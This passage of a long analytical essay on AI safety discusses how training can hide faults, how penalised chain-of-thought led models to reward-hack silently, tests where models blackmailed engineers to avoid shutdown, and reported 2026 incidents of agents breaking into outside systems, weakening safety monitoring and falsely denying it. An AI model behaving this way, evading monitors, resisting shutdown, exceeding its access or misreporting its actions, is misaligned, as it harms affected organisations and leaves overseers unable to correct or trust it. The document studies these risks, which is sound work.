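He thinks the same flaw affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's answers. This training corrects some faults, but it also favours any fault that people regularly overlook. The model doesn't have to be clever or want to deceive anyone for this to happen.

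Suppose a system has 100 faults and its developer can see 80 of them. The developer trains the system until only eight still show. If the training removed 60 faults and taught the system to hide another 12, then 40 remain, and 32 of those are hidden. The system is better than it was, but the developer has seen faults fall by 90 per cent when the total fell by only 60 per cent. Four in five of the remaining faults are now hidden, compared with one in five at the start.

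A similar problem arises when developers penalise an AI agent for breaking safety rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Say that breaking the rule adds g to the reward, the monitor catches a violation with probability d, and the penalty is L. Training then favours breaking the rule when

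g > d × L

If an agent gains 1 from breaking a rule and loses 5 when caught, the monitor has to catch at least one violation in five to remove the incentive to break it. A monitor that catches 30 per cent is sufficient. But if more training makes the agent better at evasion and the monitor catches only 10 per cent, the agent again gains on average from breaking the rule. The developer could raise the penalty to 15, but that would also increase the agent's incentive to avoid getting caught. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but the agent can still learn to evade them.

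Companies reward people for hiding problems all the time. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this because wiping it out was very hard with the abilities people had in the twentieth century. His argument therefore depends on AI systems becoming capable enough for a hidden fault to be ruinous.

### Faults nobody thinks to look for

Sometimes a fault is missed because nobody asks about it, even though nobody is hiding it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in their garages. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world. Then someone realises that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have said so if asked, but no test of the generator would have prompted anyone to ask.

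An AI system could suggest what to ask, but people might not know whether to believe it. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to choose between them, and he would have to mix explosives without understanding the recipe to test the powder.

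Other harms appear too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of an engine would not have shown what the lead did to people. That took decades of very widespread use to discover. Wentworth worries about a similar harm that makes people less intelligent or more aggressive, because it would also make them worse at noticing and correcting the problem.

AI developers already discover some abilities only after release. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not exist yet.

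### Can very careful people still iterate?

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, gives a partial reply. He agrees with Wentworth that developers who tried to reach a safe superintelligence by trial and error would probably fail, and he thinks the attempt would be reckless, but he doesn't share Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

Harms's example is an AI system called Yunna, which works like a team of a thousand very clever people. It is mostly corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, but its training data contained mistakes and it may behave badly in unfamiliar situations. People can read its thoughts, researchers study its internal workings, and security staff set traps for it. Harms thinks that watchers this careful might notice a jump in ability and stop. Yunna might also help them find its faults, since reporting faults is part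 of being corrigible.

He groups Wentworth's dangers into three and guesses how likely each is to cause disaster: 25 per cent for capability jumps, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what people really want. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud. With the same guesses, the chance of avoiding all the dangers could be as high as 30 per cent if they tend to occur together, because a world without the most likely danger would usually be free of the others too.

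Wentworth replied that training can reward Yunna for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for faults, but can't directly reward it for doing so, and that faking the search may earn more reward. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may have cheated or memorised a trick, but each harder test gives the teacher more reason to think that the student understands. Harms accepted that motives are harder to test than ability, because an agent that knows people are watching can change its behaviour. Wentworth thinks people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually measuring neither, and may not even learn whether to become more or less confident.

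They disagree partly about what happens inside a model when people correct its visible behaviour. Nobody can test this on Yunna, but developers have run similar experiments on current models.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

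*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

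Someone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had more than halved. If the 26 per cent rise in signs reflects the real number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. But in a similar Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the first run. OpenAI had found a similar effect in an experiment on o3-mini, according to *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. When researchers rewarded the model for hacking but punished it for reasoning openly about hacking, it learned to hack in ways their monitor missed.

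These results support Wentworth's story about the dashboard, though they don't show that every correction works this way. Training penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts but still rewarded it for taking them. Google concludes that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Training on the test

Anthropic's researchers have studied correcting a model by showing it good behaviour, without punishing bad behaviour. In earlier tests, AI models in invented dilemmas had sometimes done terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this fault from Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on different kinds of examples. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for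 a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, and the AI explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

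The first attempt used thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations almost the same as those in the tests, and it lowered the failure rate by only about a third. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Although these looked quite unlike the tests, they worked as well as the largest set of examples with about a 28th of the text.

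Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place. Anthropic had trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. The model trained on advice did best overall in an older version of the audits.

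The details of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can receive identical alignment training and end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

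This is fairly good news for developers, because it means a correction can reduce faults it did not target. It also answers part of Wentworth's argument, which was about corrections that reward good appearances. But the researchers could confirm this wider effect only by running other tests, which were also limited to situations someone had thought of. Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in the summer of 2026 and still found some in simulations with leading models from several companies. It also described a real case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was not blackmail, but it was similar enough to suggest that the invented dilemmas were testing for behaviour that can occur in real use.

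### Training that nobody planned

Releasing a model can also change the next one without any decision by the developer. Users share the answers they like, some end up on the web, and companies train later models on text from the web. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 partly on web pages that included text people had written with GPT-3.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved that this amounts to a form of reinforcement learning. A standard method called REINFORCE changes a model in the direction given by the average of

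R × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to task x, R is the reward, and the term with ∇ is the change that makes this answer more likely. Suppose R is 1 for every answer that people keep and 0 for every answer they throw away. The discarded answers then disappear from the average, and what remains points in the same direction as ordinary training on the answers people kept. In effect, the users have chosen a reward, although nobody wrote it down. (Answers from older models need an extra weighting, but the result still holds.)

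Repeatedly training a model on its own correct solutions can greatly improve its performance. Corrêa and colleagues gave a small model 1,000 planning problems of each of three kinds, trained it on its correct solutions and repeated the process. After five generations, it solved about three times as many problems of two kinds and five times as many of the third. It also found longer plans than the original model could.

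A computer program checked those solutions, so the hidden reward was for being right. Web users may reward something else, such as flattery. Suppose one answer in ten flatters the user, and people are twice as likely to share the flattering ones. If each new model learned only from the shared answers of the previous model, 18 per cent of answers would flatter after one generation and 78 per cent after five. Real training includes much other text, which would slow this growth. The experiments also did not test for harmful behaviour. But OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar cause, since part of its reward came openly from users' ratings. When the reward is hidden in the training data, developers may not know there is a reward to remove.

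### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, and these break-ins give a better idea of how patching works under pressure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The best documented incident began in July during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, when agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that an internal research model trained to be very persistent was mainly responsible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first known action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July, 12 days after the first known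 action, that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that came well before the attack. According to OpenAI's own account, the agents had been leaving messages for one another inside its systems for months. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis in August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the analysis can't show how much the company missed before then.

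According to OpenAI's technical report, the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but they were not applied to this test. Patching the public version does not help when a trial goes wrong inside the company. OpenAI has since planned tighter network restrictions, more monitoring, better alignment training and a central team for responding to incidents.

Another safeguard hindered the response. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. The filters are meant to stop hackers from using the models, but they could not distinguish a hacker from a victim investigating a hack. A slower investigation can lengthen the correction time.

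The Medicare case took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia opened a forensic investigation because an agent had read private files and written others to a government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the damage, because if the harm had doubled every week, it would have grown about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. Forlini describes two other cases that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose for months.

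Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Irregular traced the breaches by all four companies' models to a single issue. The companies announced them separately over several weeks, so outsiders had little chance to see early on that the breaches were related.

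Most of the 19 published cases happened before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show on their own whether similar faults returned after the repairs. They show that OpenAI was slow to find and report faults, not that its patches failed. Later cases are more troubling. On 20 October, ABC News reported that two agents had recently treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them had falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents' persistence had also helped cause the July attack, so the new cases look at least related to it.

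The number of reports may be growing partly because companies are getting better at searching for faults. In September OpenAI introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The six cases it disclosed that month were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company may be getting safer even if it finds more faults after looking harder, and it may find none because it isn't looking.

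In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Successful patching would produce this result, but a developer would see roughly the same thing if models had learned to cheat less when they recognised a test. The result is therefore most convincing where the developer has another way to check what a model is doing.

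### A monitor that is getting weaker

OpenAI has mainly tried to find out by reading its models' chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why this seemed so promising. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good.

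But Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, and some of the pressure from that supervision reaches the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any of it down.

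The problem may get worse when models do some of their reasoning outside ordinary language. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model does this. The method saves computing power but leaves people less of the reasoning to read.

The timing is awkward because OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack had just listed more chain-of-thought monitoring among its repairs. This may still be sensible, since a weakening monitor can catch a great deal and Pachocki hopes to combine it with methods that read a model's internal activity. But developers would be relying on it most while training the systems it may be least able to read.

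Pachocki also takes the attack as evidence that correction has limits. The agents did not trick anyone into helping them, which suggests they kept to one boundary from their training, but they still broke into computers, against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. He thinks GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, but he is not confident that alignment will keep improving faster than ability.

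### Could better safety make the first disaster worse?

Patches may leave dangerous faults in place. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety*, arguing that safety measures can make things worse even when they work.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually, and a fall from higher up could kill her. So it would be wrong to give it to her. They think AI safety may be like the chalk, because it lets systems grow more powerful before they fail. The argument has four premises:

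1. A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion depends largely on the first premise. Suppose a failure of the first release would do one unit of damage, and the damage from a failure grows by 4 per cent with each release. Safety measures cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent per release. The table gives the average damage from the first failure, counting zero if there isn't one.

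| Chance of failure per release | Releases never stop | Releases stop after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.9 |

If releases go on forever, both developers are certain to fail, and the safer one does more than twice as much damage when it fails. If they stop after 20 releases, the safer developer has a 36 per cent chance of never failing, compared with 12 per cent for the other, and does less damage on average. The argument therefore works only if failure is certain, or nearly so, as well as increasingly harmful.

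Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and quickly enough that failure isn't certain. They doubt this because every safety measure depends on people or machines that sometimes fail, and because near-perfect safety requires fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. This is a reasonable argument that patching can't reduce risk below some minimum, but it doesn't prove that such a minimum exists, or that people will keep making more powerful systems until that risk leads to failure.

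Another reply is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give an example against their own rule. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and people can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack is worse, because the town is bigger, but they should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will come whatever people do, and that a small disaster might prevent a larger one. That is true, but it also weakens the certainty their first premise needs.

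People might also learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This seems to overlook that what people learn from one fall can change the next climb. The Hugging Face attack also fell far short of the 10,000 deaths that their definition of failure requires. A safety measure can postpone the first failure in their sense while leaving many smaller accidents for people to learn from.

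The last kind of reply is to limit the damage from a fall rather than prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues warn that this can also encourage people to build more powerful systems, and that some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone. But they allow that it might be a great idea to give the climber handles fixed to the rock, which would help her climb higher and which she could also grab on the way down. A patch that makes an AI system look reliable, so that people trust it with more, is more like the chalk unless it also limits what the system can do when it fails.

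## When is it better to wait than to try?

A developer that isn't sure its patches have removed the dangerous faults could hold back its next system until it knows more. But while it waits, people go without the medicines or income the system might have brought them, and they stay exposed to any danger the system could have reduced. On the strictest view, nobody should try something that could ruin everyone until they can show that it is safe, whatever people lose by waiting.

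### Proof before release

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action might severely harm health or the environment worldwide, people should not take it without "scientific near-certainty about its safety", and whoever proposes the action must supply the proof.

Taleb and colleagues want proof of safety beforehand because evidence of ruin would come too late. They refuse to weigh harms against benefits when ruin is possible, because they treat permanent harm as infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

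Taken literally, this argument forbids every option, including doing nothing, just as choosing by growth rate would. Critics often use the simpler example that crossing the road is never completely safe, so anyone who accepts the argument should stay at home.

Taleb and colleagues reply that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread. Other people carry on, and may cross more carefully. They apply the rule only to systemic harm, which can spread through a whole connected system and can't be reversed. For local harm, even when it is large, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would not apply the rule to small-scale nuclear power, because even a terrible accident reaches a limited area. Genetically modified crops would fall under the rule because they can breed with wild plants and couldn't be recalled.

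The other common objection is that refusing a technology can also be ruinous. Supporters of genetically modified crops argued that people might starve without them. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that hunger has safer remedies. For example, the United States was making more than 40 per cent of its corn into fuel, and they calculate that this corn could have fed about two thirds of a billion people.

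That is a good answer when a safer remedy exists. But suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing ruin, and would prevent a pandemic that has a one in 100 chance of causing ruin. If both harms are infinite, the rule can't be used to compare them. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding something new, because new interventions have unforeseen effects. That preference is sensible in general, but following it here would mean accepting ten times the risk of ruin.

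It is also hard to see how a new technology could meet the standard of near-certainty. Taleb and colleagues say that a safe record means little unless it is very long, but nobody can build a record without trying the technology. Proof that it is safe would have to come from theory or from tests in which any failure stayed local.

The distinction between local and systemic harm is still useful for AI. A system that schedules operations at one hospital can do only local harm. A model that could copy itself across networks or teach people to make a virus might do systemic harm. An ordinary system might too, if every hospital used it.

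### Wildavsky and trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky argued in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety* that demanding proof of safety, a policy he called "trial without error", would make people less safe. Short (1990) reviewed the book and set out its main argument in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*.

Wildavsky compares two strategies for handling danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting many people try things and getting good at recovering when something goes wrong. He argues that safety and harm come from the same things, so a regulator who blocks a drug because of its side effects also blocks the cures it would provide. He also thinks a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks. For example, restaurant food in a city stays good partly because bad restaurants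 close.

He accepts that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. When either condition is missing, he prefers resilience, because preventive measures may target the wrong danger and use up money that could have made people safer in other ways.

History provides some support for trial and error. Wildavsky (1980) observes in *Richer is Safer* that between 1870 and 1970 people became safer from accidents and disease as industry and wealth grew, except possibly at the highest levels of wealth. But society survived every hazard in that record, so it shows that trial and error can work well with boilers and medicines but provides little evidence about hazards that would end the trial-and-error process.

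Short agrees that people often have to take early risks to become safer later, but he objects to the claim that new technologies must do more good than harm because society keeps getting safer. Some of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society without much concern for who gets which, and people hurt by someone else's experiment may not care that the average person gained. His argument for backups also depends, as he acknowledges, on failures being independent.

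Wildavsky and Taleb's group both favor small, local experiments whose failures teach people something. They differ most over how to respond to uncertainty. Wildavsky thinks people should experiment more when they know less, because their predictions are probably wrong. Taleb and colleagues think ignorance calls for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Each has a good case for a different kind of error. A trial is a low-risk way to resolve the uncertainty if the worst result is a failed product, but when the worst result is ruin, not knowing how likely it is gives people a reason to hold back.

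### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took a long time to change the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and people and organisations then have to adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. That would leave time to notice problems and prepare for them. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

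Slow adoption protects people from harms that come from using a system, such as when a hospital relies on one that makes mistakes. It helps less against a system that does damage before anyone has bought it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the agents had no customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main view in 2026 but qualified it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In a Substack note, Narayanan adds that fully autonomous self-improvement is the point where people could lose control, and that regulators would do better to target it than to limit computing power.

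They are less settled on how well prepared people are. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe preparations for catastrophic risks as "on track". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences and say it must become central. They also accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to delay as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of delay that keeps people in more danger.

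So even Narayanan and Kapoor's argument now depends partly on how close recursive self-improvement is, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a test that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and withheld from publication the evidence that METR had found most useful.

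Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The two views are compatible, since learning from weaker systems takes time and there may be too little left.

### What an option is worth

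Economists can put a value on waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving land and developing it, when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about what the land is worth. They showed that developing it now has a hidden downside, even for someone who isn't averse to risk, because it removes the option to decide later with better information.

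Suppose a company can publish an AI model's weights, which nobody can take back. The release is equally likely to be worth 100 or to do harm worth 80, so the average is a gain of 10. If the company waits a year, it will learn which outcome to expect and publish only if the model is good. The delay reduces the value of a good release to 90, so waiting gives an even chance of gaining 90 or nothing, an average of 45. Waiting is much better, even though releasing now also has a positive average.

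Now suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after a year. A bad model then does harm worth 5 instead of 80. Releasing immediately has an equal chance of gaining 100 or losing 5, an average gain of 47.5, which is slightly better than waiting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, a new technology makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster, and society learns about this danger over time. The model implies that industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology calls for slower adoption. Unregulated companies in the model adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

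Joshua Gans replied in 2024 that this conclusion depends on how people learn. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying its use also delays the discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, particularly if people can reverse it. In the example with the weights, the company found out just by waiting a year. If it could find out only by releasing the model, it would learn nothing by waiting.

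Both models are probably right about some harms. OpenAI didn't learn how many users would enjoy flattery until it had released a flattering model. But researchers don't need to release a model to the public to study whether it helps people make a virus. Developers have the most reason to wait when an error would be irreversible and they can learn about it without releasing the model. If they can learn only through release and the error would be ruinous, both waiting and releasing have serious drawbacks, and smaller or better contained trials are very useful.

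### Growth against existential risk

Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. His answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's income to the person living it, and AI would make everyone 50 times richer but might kill them all. The table gives the highest risk people would accept. As in the earlier investment example, γ measures risk aversion, and a higher γ means extra income loses value faster.

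| γ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 5% |

With a γ of 2, people would not accept a risk above about 14 per cent even for unlimited wealth, because after a while more money hardly improves their lives. But Jones found that even cautious people would accept much more risk if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, or 80 with AI, might accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if they counted only their own years, though few parents would count only their own.

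Jones assumes a trade-off between growth and survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it may not exist. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation passes through each level once. The total hazard is

∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

where δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A and v(A) is how fast technology is advancing at that level. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Suppose there is a dangerous period with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and safety afterwards. If it lasts 50 years, the chance of ruin is 39 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22 per cent. If people stop halfway, they face the same 1 per cent every year and ruin is eventually certain.

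Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, much as Wildavsky did, that the danger may pass because people are willing to give up more income for safety as they get richer. The hazard may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. People who expect a wealthier future also have more to protect now.

The argument holds only if someone sets reasonably good safety policy and all the technologies that affect the hazard speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the technologies don't speed up together. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while other technology multiplies it. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of ruin ever happening is about 2 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and safety does not speed up too, ruin is certain.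 Speeding up AI without speeding up the work that makes it safe looks more like this example than like their main model.

Some risks also come from developing a technology rather than living with it afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these transition risks and give the example of building an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown. Suppose the hazard rate from development is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. The total hazard is then proportional to v^(ζ − 1), the same kind of formula as for the size of capability steps. If ζ is 1, as Jones assumes, each experiment has its own risk and speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, because rushed or simultaneous experiments are more dangerous, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard. Careful policy can reduce or even reverse this effect.

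### Comparing this year with next year

Releasing an AI system may cause a catastrophe, but waiting leaves people exposed to background risk, the chance of catastrophe from other causes such as pandemics or nuclear war. The system might help to reduce that risk.

Suppose releasing an AI system has a 2 per cent chance of causing ruin, and a year of safety work would cut this to 1.5 per cent. Once in use, the system would lower the background risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent a year.

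| | Release now | Release in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk this year | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Risk from the release | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Total | 2.2% | 1.8% |

From the second year on, the background risk is 0.2 per cent whether or not we wait. Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points, and is the better choice unless the other benefits of having the system a year earlier are worth more than that. Those benefits would have to be large, because a 0.4 per cent risk to eight billion people means 32 million deaths on average, about half the number of people who die each year from all causes.

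The same calculation shows how long to wait. If each further year of work removes a quarter of the remaining risk from the release, the yearly improvement shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.38, then 0.28, and so on. After six years, another year of work would reduce the risk by less than the 0.1 points lost by waiting, so the developer should release the system then, with a remaining risk of about 0.36 per cent. If waiting also meant losing other benefits worth 0.2 points a year, the developer should wait only two years.

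Waiting is better only if the developer uses the time to reduce the risk of release. If that risk is still 2 per cent after a year, waiting has added 0.1 percentage points of risk and gained nothing. The same condition applies to a short pause, such as the six weeks Anthropic announced in November 2026. If no amount of waiting would help, the choice is between releasing now and never releasing, and it would take about 20 years of lower background risk to make up for the danger of releasing the system.

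The figures are invented, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different ones. If the system would cut the background risk by a full percentage point a year, for example, releasing it now is safer. The calculation also counts only survival. Someone dying of a disease that the system might cure could reasonably prefer an earlier release.

### A rival who will not wait

Developers often say that if they wait, someone less careful will go first. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar system with a 3 per cent chance of ruin. If the rival will release it whatever the first developer does, that 3 per cent applies whether or not the first developer waits. Releasing would add a second risk, and waiting is still better by about 0.4 points.

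The answer changes if going first would stop the rival, for instance by taking its customers. Waiting would then reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points but leave the rival's 3 per cent risk, which the developer could have prevented. Going first is therefore safer if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of stopping the rival permanently. The developer has to estimate that chance honestly, because an early release may instead make the rival hurry. Waiting may also persuade the rival to wait. If a year's work would cut the rival's risk from 3 to 2.25 per cent, raising the chance that the rival waits by 50 percentage points would reduce the expected risk by almost another 0.4 points.

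Two equally careful companies can still leave each other worse off. Ignoring background risk, suppose each company's release carries a 2 per cent risk now or 1.5 per cent in a year. Each company thinks releasing first is worth as much as a 0.6-point increase in the chance of survival, and that releasing second is equally bad. Whatever the other does, releasing now adds 0.5 points of risk but improves the company's position by the equivalent of 0.6 points, so both release now. Neither gets ahead, and their combined risk is about 4 per cent instead of the 3 per cent it would have been if both had waited.

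Governments can reason in the same way. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Donald Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." A government that sees the prize as that large may find coming second intolerable. But if an AI system would ruin everyone, neither side can win, and both would gain from an agreement to wait that each could verify.

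### Who may accept the risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a family in a taxi. A bridge is opening ahead, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most people would refuse. Häggström admits that AI offers far more than five minutes, but it also puts far more lives at risk, nobody knows the probability, and the people at risk, unlike the family in the taxi, have not been asked.

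Häggström accepts that people can't avoid every risk. Crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start one in 1914. So some probability of extinction must be small enough to ignore. But even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls a lot of corpses for a single product. He doesn't think this figure settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

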